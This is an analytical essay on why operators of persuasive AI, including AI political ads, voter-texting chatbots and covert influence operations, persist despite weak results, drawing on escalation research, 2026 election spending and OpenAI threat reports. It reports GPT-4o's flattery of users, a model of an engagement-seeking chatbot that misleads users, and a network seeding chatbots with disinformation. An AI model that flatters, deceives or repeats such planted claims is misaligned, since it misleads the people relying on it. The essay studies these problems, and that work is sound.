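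People in this kind of game don't always compete. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Role of Information in Setting Advertising Budgets*, Corfman and Lehmann had participants set budgets in such a game. Most competed, but their choices also depended on what the opponent had done last time and whether they expected to keep facing each other. In the shop example, a shop that breaks a truce gains $10,000 in the first year, then loses $10,000 every year after that if its rival retaliates. Two shops on the same street might therefore hold back for decades, but two candidates have much less reason to, because their contest ends on election day.

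Some evidence suggests that AI companies reason this way about engagement. OpenAI's "code orange" of October 2025 came with a goal of 5% more daily users and warned staff of intense competitive pressure, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Gizmodo. Around the same time, OpenAI announced that it would relax some safety restrictions, allowing chatbots more "personality" and erotica for verified adults. The timing is consistent with OpenAI loosening its rules because of its rivals, though it may have wanted to loosen them anyway.

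Competition can also push the other way. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's "code red" in December, when it delayed its advertising plans so it could improve ChatGPT, followed the release of Google's Gemini 3. The phrase itself is not strong evidence of alarm, because OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, says in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company has used it several times to get staff to concentrate on one goal.

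The evidence from political campaigns is more mixed. A spokesperson for Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York told NOTUS that commercials for the New Jersey governor's race were flooding local media, so the campaign made a deliberately cartoonish AI ad to stand out. The campaign was competing, but for attention, and partly with candidates in another state.

Rivalry alone doesn't make a party copy its opponent's use of AI. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) found in April that Democrats, with few exceptions, weren't using AI in their ads. The Democratic National Committee had barred staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Google's Gemini. Many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs. They may also have doubted that AI ads win votes, in which case staying out made sense.

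### Learning from a failed version

A failure can be worth its cost if it improves the next attempt. Suppose the company in the first example learns enough from one failed campaign to raise the next one's chance of success from 5% to 8%. The expected profit on that campaign rises from $5,000 to $14,000, so the lesson is worth $9,000. If it helps each of the next ten campaigns as much, it is worth $90,000, more than the $10,000 the failure cost. If the company never runs another campaign, or would have made the same changes anyway, the lesson is worth nothing.

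A company that expects to run a chatbot for years has time to use what it learns from failures. A candidate who runs for office only once doesn't, but the contractor who built the candidate's chatbot can use the lessons for the next client. The contractor therefore has a legitimate reason to want the experiment, even though the candidate has an equally good reason not to pay for it.

Whether continuing is worthwhile also depends on what the operator recorded. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model, they knew how much each conversation had changed its participant's views. A campaign that has only transcripts and reply rates can learn to get more replies, but it can't tell which messages changed anyone's mind. Even the researchers' much better data barely made leading commercial models more persuasive, so a campaign using one of those models probably has little to gain from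 collecting more data.

The covert-assistant experiment is a good example of useful learning. Velez and colleagues nearly doubled the assistant's reach partway through, but the assistant still barely changed anyone's views. An operator in their position would have fixed the obvious problem and then found another, which is a fairly good reason to stop.

Learning is an excuse for continuing when nobody can say what the next version will do differently. A manager can check for this beforehand by writing down which result would end the project. If no result would, the operator isn't deploying the chatbot to learn. Learning is also an excuse if the operator could have learned the same thing from 500 conversations as from 100,000, or if the test was too weak to learn anything from.

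### Knee-deep in the big muddy

In 1976 Barry Staw published an experiment on why people keep putting money into failing projects. Business students played an executive at a struggling company and chose which of its two divisions should get an extra $10 million for research and development. Some then saw five years of results in which the division they chose recovered, while others saw it get worse as the other division improved. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

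Students who got bad news about the division they had originally chosen gave it 64.8% of the money, or about $13 million, while those who got good news gave theirs 46.0%, or about $9 million. Students who took over after someone else had made the first choice put much less into the failing division. Staw called this tendency escalation of commitment. He argued that people invest more in a failing choice because they want to justify having made it.

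Researchers have had trouble repeating this well-known finding. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) adapted Staw's materials to decisions about advertising or product design, which are closer to those an operator of persuasive AI faces. Across seven comparisons, the 365 students put 54.1% into their original choice after bad news and 55.2% after good news.

The experiment seems clearly to have found no escalation, but it could have missed a modest urge to rescue the struggling division. Everyone in it had made the first choice, so Armstrong and colleagues could compare only good news with bad. Sensible investors tend to favour a division that is doing well, which could have masked that urge. Comparing people who chose the failing project with people who inherited it is a better test, because the project's prospects are the same for both.

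Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, did compare those groups. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants invested about the same whether or not they had made the first choice, and gave more to the projects that were doing better. However, the researchers did not ask participants to explain their first choice in writing, as Staw's students had. That step may have mattered a lot if escalation comes from a need to justify oneself, and a real manager has usually written a whole proposal.

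Other results are more favourable to Staw. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) found that people react differently to bad news when they made the investment themselves and when the news comes with a financial loss. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people who have already spent more time or money are more likely to persist. Journals prefer positive results, so those studies may well exaggerate the effect. Escalation is probably real, but weaker and less dependable than the original experiment suggested.

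Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* that people responsible for a failed choice searched for information as fairly as anyone else. But they judged information in favour of reinvesting more generously than others did, which partly explained why they put in more money. So a manager could commission an honest review of a failed chatbot, read all of it, and still conclude that the hopeful parts mattered most.

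### Stubbornness or good judgement

Outsiders usually can't tell whether someone is escalating. Schultze and colleagues point out that nobody can normally say how much reinvestment would be correct. Staw's students had no forecasts for either division, so they could reasonably have backed either one. A failing division might even have needed the money more.

Economists recommend ignoring sunk costs, money already spent that can't be recovered, and considering only what further spending will earn. The company that has lost $200,000 on twenty failed campaigns should ignore that loss and run another only if it has better than a 3.3% chance of success. An observer can't tell from the payment alone whether a manager who funds a twenty-first campaign has worked this out carefully or is unable to give up.

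One way to check whether a manager is continuing out of stubbornness is to ask someone who didn't make the first decision. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* and found conditional support for giving the later decision to a different person. If a new manager with the same evidence would also continue, the old one was probably not just being stubborn.

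Persisting can also benefit a manager while harming the organisation. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, found that people place more trust in decision makers who escalate their commitment than in those who don't. The essayist Gwern argues that politicians and officials found it in their own interest at every stage to continue with Concorde, the supersonic airliner that the British government privately considered a commercial disaster. Somebody who championed a company's chatbot and now has to decide its future is in much the same position, because cancelling it means admitting a mistake.

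### Harm to outsiders

So far, these calculations include only the operator's money. Suppose each campaign in the first example also does $8,000 of harm to other people, for instance by misleading customers into buying things they can't use. The operator still expects to make $5,000 per attempt, but society loses $3,000 overall. Over twenty attempts, the operator expects to make $100,000 and do $160,000 of harm to others.

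Even this is generous to the operator, because it counts the $300,000 from a success as new wealth. If all of it came from a competitor's sales, as in the example of the two shops, society would lose $18,000 per attempt in harm and campaign costs. In either case, the operator has no financial reason to stop unless someone, such as a court, makes it pay for the harm.

Sellers have long profited from products that don't work. The economists Glaeser and Ujhelyi give the example of nineteenth-century patent medicines, which were disguised alcohol sold with false health claims. The sellers' profits didn't depend on anyone getting better.

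Profitable deception doesn't always leave people worse off than if they had never used the product. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an emotional support chatbot that gains whenever someone talks to it. Suppose talking would help a user on 30% of evenings and harm them on the rest, and the harm on a bad evening is one and a half times the benefit on a good one. Without guidance, the user would never talk to it. The chatbot's best strategy is to recommend a conversation on all of the good evenings and on another 20% of evenings when it would do harm. The user then talks to it on half of all evenings, and their gains and losses cancel out.

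That user is no worse off on average than someone without the chatbot. But they would have been better off with an honest chatbot, which would have recommended only the good evenings. The result depends on users knowing roughly how often the chatbot misleads them. People who trust it too much would talk to it even when they'd be better off without it.

Lower costs make the problem worse in one respect. If an attempt costs $10,000 and does $8,000 of harm, the operator profits from any idea with more than a 3.3% chance of success, but society benefits only if the chance is above 6%. If the cost falls to $1,000 and the harm stays the same, those thresholds fall to 0.33% and 3%. Some ideas that were harmful on balance become worthwhile, including the one with a 5% chance. But the operator can now also profit from ideas with a 1% or 2% chance, which were too expensive to try before and still do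 more harm than good. These probably far outnumber the ideas that become worthwhile.

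## How campaigns and covert influence operations persist with weak results

American campaigns and political groups spent at least $187 million promoting ads made wholly or partly with AI before the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times what they spent on such ads in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90% of the money came from Republicans and their allies, and their party then did badly. This is weak support for Tadepalli's inference that AI persuasion doesn't work, because the $187 million is a poor measure of how much persuading AI did and an election result is a poor test of its effect.

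### What the $187 million bought

The number comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. According to *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the group's staff follow news reports about AI ads, search for ads with an AI disclaimer, and look for artificial images in the other ads they track. They certainly miss some, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI.

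| Count published in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending | Republican share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | – |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million | 83% |
| October | 220 | $137 million | 88% |
| Latest | – | at least $187 million | about 90% |

Deck applies the 90% figure to the number of ads, while Tadepalli applies it to spending. Tadepalli is probably right, because Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that Republicans accounted for 81% of the ads in October but 88% of the spending.

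The count includes any ad that AI "generated or enhanced", whether the AI imitated a candidate or merely replaced stock footage of a handshake. The spending figure is an estimate of what sponsors paid to run each ad on television and online. If a campaign spends $1 million showing an ad that contains one AI-generated handshake, the total includes the full $1 million, though the AI may have cost a few dollars.

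People seem to have designed most of these ads. In April, a Republican group released one that showed the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown as a birthday guest who won't go home, stabbing at leftover cake and pocketing a noisemaker. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) uses it to show how AI lets campaigns make lifelike ads quickly and cheaply, but the joke would have worked with an actor. According to PolitiFact, Senate Republicans had an AI-generated version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, read out posts that the real Talarico had written. AI replaced the filming, but the campaign still had to decide what would put voters off.

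AI ads were also a small part of election ad spending. Total spending passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the $187 million is less than 3% of it.

### Cheaper ads and more airtime

When consultants explain why they use AI, they talk more about cost than persuasion. "It is about efficiency and it is about cost," Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants told NOTUS. She gave the example of a small campaign that needs many digital ads but doesn't have $200,000 to produce them.

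The money AI saves on production can justify a less persuasive ad, because the campaign can spend it on airtime. If a campaign with $1 million for advertising spends $200,000 on production, it has $800,000 left for airtime. If AI cuts production to $20,000, the campaign has $980,000 left. If the effect grows in proportion to airtime, the AI ad needs to be only 82% as persuasive per showing to have the same total effect. With the same production costs, a campaign with $300,000 could accept an ad 36% as persuasive, because its airtime budget would rise from $100,000 to $280,000. The saving hardly matters for a Senate campaign with $50 million.

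Consultants use AI for much more than advertising. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a survey by Sweet's association in which 83% of political professionals used AI for work at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier. They use it to draft scripts and fundraising emails and to analyse data. Republican strategists also use it to simulate how voters will react to events such as the Iran war, Axios reports. Yet in a survey described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, only 15% of consultants named creative content as a valuable use. A consultant who thinks AI ads are useless could therefore still have good reasons to renew AI subscriptions.

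In the spring, strategists and experts told reporters that the ads appeared to be effective, according to The Express Tribune (2026). After the election, campaigns acknowledged that the ads had not been very effective, according to Tadepalli, who cites reporting by the journalism institute Poynter. The later judgement is more believable in one respect, because people seldom volunteer that they wasted money. But staff who have just lost are also looking for something to blame, and an ad is easier to blame than the candidate. We can't learn from either judgement how the same voters would have behaved without the ads.

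Unfavourable surveys haven't stopped campaigns from using AI either. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, describes a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. In another survey, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make a fake video of an opponent saying something they never said. Campaigns made such videos anyway. They risked less than one would expect from that survey, because only 27% of the AI ads counted in October carried a disclaimer, and voters who don't notice the AI won't object to it. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the missing labels. Ridout also told Rogelberg that voters who recognise an ad as AI may still be influenced by the false information in it.

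### Texting voters by the thousand

Chatbots that text voters are much closer to the AI persuasion that researchers have tested. CBS News reports that a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions on how to talk to voters, and that in some cases the model is used to try to change voters' minds as well as to gather their concerns.

Ace Parsi, the West Virginia Democrat who dislikes AI, said using it was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He has drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people haven't agreed to. But he was running in a strongly Republican state and hoped the texts would make more people feel "seen and listened to".

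Technology companies had been selling similar tools to long-shot candidates for several years. In December 2023, Reuters reported that the firm Civox had supplied an AI phone caller named Ashley to Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania. Daniels lost the primary the following spring. More than two years later, a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents that phone voters and try to persuade them were on the horizon. Such a product can evidently keep seeming promising for a long time in a market where most customers are new.

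In the 2026 campaign where 1.7% of targeted voters responded, only 10% to 20% of respondents stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to Tadepalli, who cites CBS News. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that means 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. If only the long exchanges persuaded anyone, and did so as well as the overt conversation about basic income, the campaign would change 36 to 71 minds.

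That estimate probably assumes longer conversations than necessary. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the conversations that moved some voters in the 2024 presidential race lasted about six minutes on average. But the estimate's other assumptions are generous, since voters are harder to move on candidates than on basic income, and the people who stay for an hour may already be supporters.

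A campaign that mainly wants to listen could be satisfied with 1,700 replies, but it shouldn't treat them as a poll, because people who answer a chatbot may have different concerns from the 98% who ignored it. The 1.7% reply rate is also hard to judge until someone compares it with the rate for texts from volunteers.

### Why the election result can't settle it

Republicans did most of the AI advertising in the 2026 election, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if the advertising had worked, Republicans should have gained support late in the campaign and beaten their polls. Tadepalli concludes that whatever moved voters, "it doesn't look like AI persuasion".

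Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the AI ads, and they might have lost by more. Voters were worried about the cost of living and approval of the president was low, as Erika Franklin Fowler notes in the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms. Republicans outspent Democrats on Senate advertising of all kinds, by $267 million to $196 million in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). If losing after spending more proved that AI ads don't work, it would prove the same about ordinary ads.

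The polling error is also far too large for anyone to detect the effect of so small a part of the campaign. Republican AI ads cost about $168 million. If Republicans and their allies paid for half of the $7 billion in advertising, about 5% of their spending went to ads with AI in them. If the party's advertising would have been worth two points without AI, and AI doubled the effect of that 5%, the party would have gained an extra tenth of a point, one fortieth of the polling error.

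The timing of the spending weakens the argument further. Sponsors had spent $137 million of the $187 million by 11 October. If those ads changed anyone's mind, polls taken in late October would have picked up much of the change, so it would not have come as a surprise on election day.

Individual defeats are no better as evidence. Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, mentions that Steve Hilton and Spencer Pratt both lost in California after starring in AI ads, Hilton as a gladiator and Pratt as Batman. But Hilton was a Republican running for governor in a state where no Republican had won a statewide race since 2006, so he would very likely have lost without the AI ads too.

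The result is evidence against the most dramatic predictions. If AI ads could shift ten voters in every hundred, Republicans would have had to be very unlucky for other factors to cancel out that effect everywhere. But a campaign manager can't use the result to tell whether an AI ad is worth half a point or nothing, and campaigns have to make decisions about effects that small.

### Campaign contact rarely changes votes

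A chatbot that persuades no one in the weeks before a general election may do no worse than the people it replaces. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero.

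"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" reports two exceptions in which campaigns did persuade voters. Campaigns could persuade people long before election day, but the effect faded. They could also persuade people when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to find voters who would mind. A chatbot that texts a broad list of voters in the last weeks of a general election meets neither condition.

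Later studies are more encouraging for campaigns. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested political ads in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. The average ad moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on vote choice could be due to chance. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) compared election results from 2000 to 2018 and found that television ads affected them, much more in contests such as state treasurer than in presidential races. Voters know little about a candidate for state treasurer, so an ad can tell them something new.

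These findings give campaigns a legitimate reason to continue. In a race likely to be decided by a point or less, a 0.7-point effect could change the outcome. Rand estimates that his team's chatbot had three to four times the effect of a standard political ad, which would be very useful to a campaign if voters were willing to talk to it.

A campaign can also change who votes without changing anyone's mind. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) covers eight months of ads against Donald Trump in five closely contested states. The ads had no detectable effect on turnout overall, but they seemed to raise it by 0.4 percentage points among likely Biden supporters and lower it by 0.3 points among likely Trump supporters. A campaign would have missed these effects if it had measured only whether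 people changed their minds, or if it had lacked a comparison group of hundreds of thousands.

Campaigns also find it hard to pick good ads by instinct. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which campaigns had tested 617 ads on more than half a million people. Some ads were noticeably more persuasive than others, but the usual theories about what makes an ad work were poor at predicting which. This is probably the best argument for using AI to make more ads, because a campaign that can afford 20 versions may persuade more voters if it tests them all and runs the best one. If it runs the candidate's favourite without testing, it only saves money on filming.

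### Who gains when the candidate loses

The consultants who buy a candidate's airtime often keep a percentage of the money as a commission. In the earlier example, the campaign spent $800,000 on airtime after filming its ad with people, so a media buyer on a 10% commission would earn $80,000. With the AI ad, the campaign spends $980,000 on airtime and the buyer earns $98,000. The buyer makes the extra $18,000 even if the AI ad is much worse and the candidate loses.

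A consultant who charges for production has the opposite incentive, because AI removes the work that clients pay for. That consultant can resist AI, or use it and keep charging the old price. The advice a candidate gets about AI therefore depends partly on how the adviser gets paid.

*Agency Problems in Political Campaigns* (Martin and Peskowitz, 2018) measures how well consultants serve their clients by comparing what firms charged for advertising in congressional campaigns with what they paid for the airtime. Inexperienced candidates paid higher markups than experienced ones, and outside political groups paid higher markups than candidates did. This is probably because people who haven't bought airtime before, or who are spending other people's money, are worse at spotting a bad deal.

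Firms working for Republicans charged more, put in less effort, and adjusted their clients' spending less as races changed. The study shows that campaign consultants can overcharge for years without their clients driving them out of business. Its data are much older than AI ads, so they are weak evidence about the Republican share of those ads. Ridout explains that share more directly, saying that Republican leaders have praised AI and their voters are less likely to object to it.

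Election results are a very poor measure of a consultant's skill, although defeats must sometimes hurt a consultant's business. Suppose a firm works on 100 races and adds a full point to each client's margin. If only three of those clients would otherwise have lost by less than a point, the firm's skill changes three results. A useless firm with the same clients would have almost the same record, with three fewer wins. In a bad year for the party, both firms can blame their losses on the president.

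Campaign activity can attract donors even if it doesn't persuade voters. An interviewee told Michigan Public (2026) that early campaign ads are "a signal to donors", as well as to activists and interest groups. Donors can watch an ad or read that the campaign held 1,700 conversations, but they can't see whether voters changed their minds. Strange AI ads also get press coverage. If a gladiator video brings in more donations than it cost, the campaign has good reason to make another, regardless of its effect on undecided voters.

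Consultants are already finding new things to sell. Tim Chambers of the consultancy Dewey Digital told Marketplace that candidates increasingly ask how to improve what chatbots say about them. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, which supports liberal candidates, leads a team that built a tool for tracking those answers. He says that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over the answers. He has an interest in saying so, but he also describes a real problem. When voters asked about the board of a Denver transit district, chatbots gave answers that seemed confused, and some suggested that it wasn't a real office. One candidate found a sensible fix that required no persuasion, which was to get himself and his opponents listed on Ballotpedia, an election website.

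### Measuring operations that hide

Investigators judge covert influence operations mostly by how far their material spreads, because these operations have no election day on which they visibly lose. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI to investigate such operations, proposed a common measure in *The Breakout Scale* (2020).

| Category | How far the operation's material has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
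| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on each of several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social media |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

This scale is practical because investigators can apply it without surveying anyone, but it measures how far a message spreads, not whether people believe it. A forged letter that a newspaper prints to debunk it counts as having reached the mainstream media, even if every reader then knows it is fake, while a rumour that convinces 5,000 people in one online group stays in category 1.

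Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on such campaigns, in May 2024, scored above 2. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report was an early look at operators using much weaker models, and it mainly showed that better writing doesn't bring an audience.

OpenAI's October 2026 report describes a more successful operation. According to Antoniuk's account of the report, the Russians behind the fake research centre in Latin America used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The centre's local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. An Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place or republish nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but its AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little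 attention.

In both cases the operators did better by reaching an audience that someone else had already built. An editor who accepts an article from an invented journalist gives it readers that a new social media account doesn't have. AI made the forgeries and articles cheaper to produce, but somebody still had to set up an office, hire people and pitch to editors. The Russian operation is therefore better evidence that old methods still work than that AI has become more persuasive.

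An official denial is also hard to interpret. It shows that a claim worried someone in government, but not that anyone believed it. The denial may itself spread the claim to people who had never heard it. A contractor who has to justify next year's budget can still cite a foreign ministry's denial as evidence that the campaign worked.

### The Social Design Agency's reports

Internal files leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor, show what such reports look like. The company worked for the Kremlin on Doppelganger, an operation best known for copying the websites of publications such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel* and filling the copies with false stories. Doppelganger was one of the five operations in OpenAI's 2024 report. European news organisations obtained the files and published stories about them in September 2024.

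VSquare's *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (2024) reports that the company recorded 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day, along with nearly 40,000 other pieces of content. The comment count comes from the company itself, which had a strong incentive to inflate it, and it doesn't measure how many people read the comments.

In *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024), Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, draws on the files to argue that the company misled its funders about its influence. When Western journalists, technology companies and governments exposed Doppelganger, the staff collected the coverage and presented it as proof that the operation mattered. Rid believes that anxious Western reporting helped the operation most.

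Exposure can hurt the state that hired a contractor, because it destroys websites and accounts that took work to build. But the contractor can still gain. New web addresses are cheap, and a foreign government's warning about the contractor's dangerous influence is publicity that would be hard to buy.

Rid's argument explains the contractor's behavior better than the Kremlin's. The files show what the company reported but not how much of it officials believed. A sensible official would discount a contractor's boasts. But that official also has superiors to impress, and 33.9 million comments would look good in a report to them too, so everyone in the chain can privately doubt the number and still benefit from passing it on.

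AI makes it easier both to produce the activity being reported and to write the report. A contractor paid for volume can produce more comments with fewer people, so the number of comments becomes an even worse guide to effort than before. A funder that simply asks for more output after a disappointing year will get it. The contractor can also have a chatbot write the report, as the staff of the fake research centre apparently did. In June 2025, OpenAI found that the operators of a Chinese operation had used ChatGPT to write a performance review describing how they set up and ran it.

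### The operations nobody catches

These cases all come from operations that someone discovered, and they may not be typical. Suppose 100 operations are running, and 20 are quiet and effective while 80 are noisy but hardly noticed by real users. If investigators catch 2 of the quiet ones and 48 of the noisy ones, they will publish 50 reports and find that 4% of operations work, when the true share is 20%.

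The bias could also run the other way, with investigators finding successes more easily than failures, because an operation that fools a newspaper attracts more attention than an account with no audience. Nobody can say which tendency is stronger without a count of the operations that went undetected. OpenAI also sees only what people do with its own models. A careful state operator can download a model and run it on its own computers, where no AI company monitors its use.

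Low engagement can also mislead investigators about what an operation was for. Tadepalli describes hundreds of fake accounts, discovered by the watchdog group the Midas Project, that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that a stranger's post ever changed anyone's mind on export controls, and he is probably right. But whoever ran the accounts may have wanted a few officials or journalists to think that the public cared, an effect that likes and shares wouldn't measure.

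Some operations may not need human readers. Pravda, a Russian network of websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had few visitors. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of its tests. If the aim was to get those claims into chatbots' answers, counting visitors would badly understate the result.

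Later evidence suggests that the network had less influence than this. In *LLM grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site. Those references appeared mostly in answers about obscure claims that better sources hadn't covered. Chatbots had trouble with questions about the Denver transit board for the same reason. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill some of those gaps by accident, and its contractor can then show the funder a screenshot of one such answer as evidence that the campaign works.

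## What makes operators withdraw or change a system

Operators rarely withdraw a persuasive system just because it persuades too few people. Pressure to change a system usually comes from outsiders who can make the operator lose customers or money, and these outsiders don't always want the system made safer.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, and did so on 13 February.

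In the January notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models now offered more warmth and customisation, and only 0.1% of users still chose the old one each day. The company did not mention any harm that people had blamed on GPT-4o.

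The 0.1% figure understates how attached people were, because free users couldn't choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it, which is still a small enough group for a company to disappoint.

OpenAI gave way to vocal users of GPT-4o twice in 2025. In April, users who mocked a flattering update helped get the update withdrawn within days. In August, fans of the model, which was known for pleasing people, got OpenAI to agree to bring it back, which kept a risky product in use. Less than three weeks later, on 26 August, the parents of Adam Raine sued the company. Their son had died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. Someone whose chatbot is feeding a delusion may not complain at all, so the worst-affected users probably add little to the pressure to withdraw a system.

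OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available through the API, the paid connection that lets outside developers build on a model, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were already making their own versions before the deadline. OpenAI also says feedback from GPT-4o's fans helped shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Those models may have kept GPT-4o's flattery along with its warmth, depending on how well the company separated the two.

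### How users catch a flatterer

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Some users discovered that ChatGPT was flattering them when they asked a rival chatbot the same question. Others noticed that it changed its position when they reworded a question. One person building a startup gave it deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported every one.

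Many of these users fixed the problem for themselves, such as by telling ChatGPT to play a critic. This is sensible, but it reduces the pressure on the operator, because the people best able to spot flattery stop receiving it while everyone else keeps the default.

Users' complaints can also mislead an operator. One person remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and dated the flattery from May, but OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic update in April. About 9% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, but the researchers had searched for posts on that subject and estimated the share from word lists. The figure therefore doesn't show how many of OpenAI's customers mind sycophancy.

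Some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation looked for affirmation, and Noshin and colleagues argue against eliminating sycophancy altogether. They are right that a cold chatbot could hurt these users, but a chatbot can comfort someone without agreeing with them. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT made it worse by readily giving illness statistics. An operator could use these users' posts to support either keeping a flattering model or dropping it.

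### Social media companies in court

Courts can make a design expensive even when most users like it. The cases that have progressed furthest accuse social media companies of making their apps addictive to children.

| Case | Where it stands | What changes for users |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta | $375 million penalty and $567 million fund; Meta plans to appeal | Court ordered limits on minors' use, notifications and chatbots |
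| Young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | $6 million verdict; companies appealed in July 2026 | Damages only |
| 47 states against Meta | Settled in August 2026 for $12 billion, plus about $5 billion if rivals accept similar terms | Daily and night-time limits for teenagers |
| Alabama against TikTok | Settled in September 2026 for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states settle | Similar promises, but weaker |
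| School districts against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap | First test case settled in May 2026; next trial due in January 2027 | – |

The Los Angeles jury reached its verdict on 25 March 2026 (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge later refused to overturn it (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta and YouTube appealed (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). Losing $6 million would be negligible for either company, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won that much, the total would be $18 billion.

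Meta settled with the states less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, before Mark Zuckerberg had testified, and admitted no wrongdoing. The guaranteed $12 billion is about 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

The product changes may matter more than the money. Meta agreed to cap teenagers' daily use, restrict their access at night, hide like counts by default and stop notifications during school hours (Ortutay; Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). These measures directly reduce engagement. A 2020 internal Meta presentation, quoted in the New Mexico judgment, used arrows to link "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent".

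The ranking system hardly changes, however. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* notes that Meta only has to remind teenagers four times a year that they can switch to a chronological feed. Few are likely to switch, since fewer than 2% of young users adopted some of Meta's earlier safety tools.

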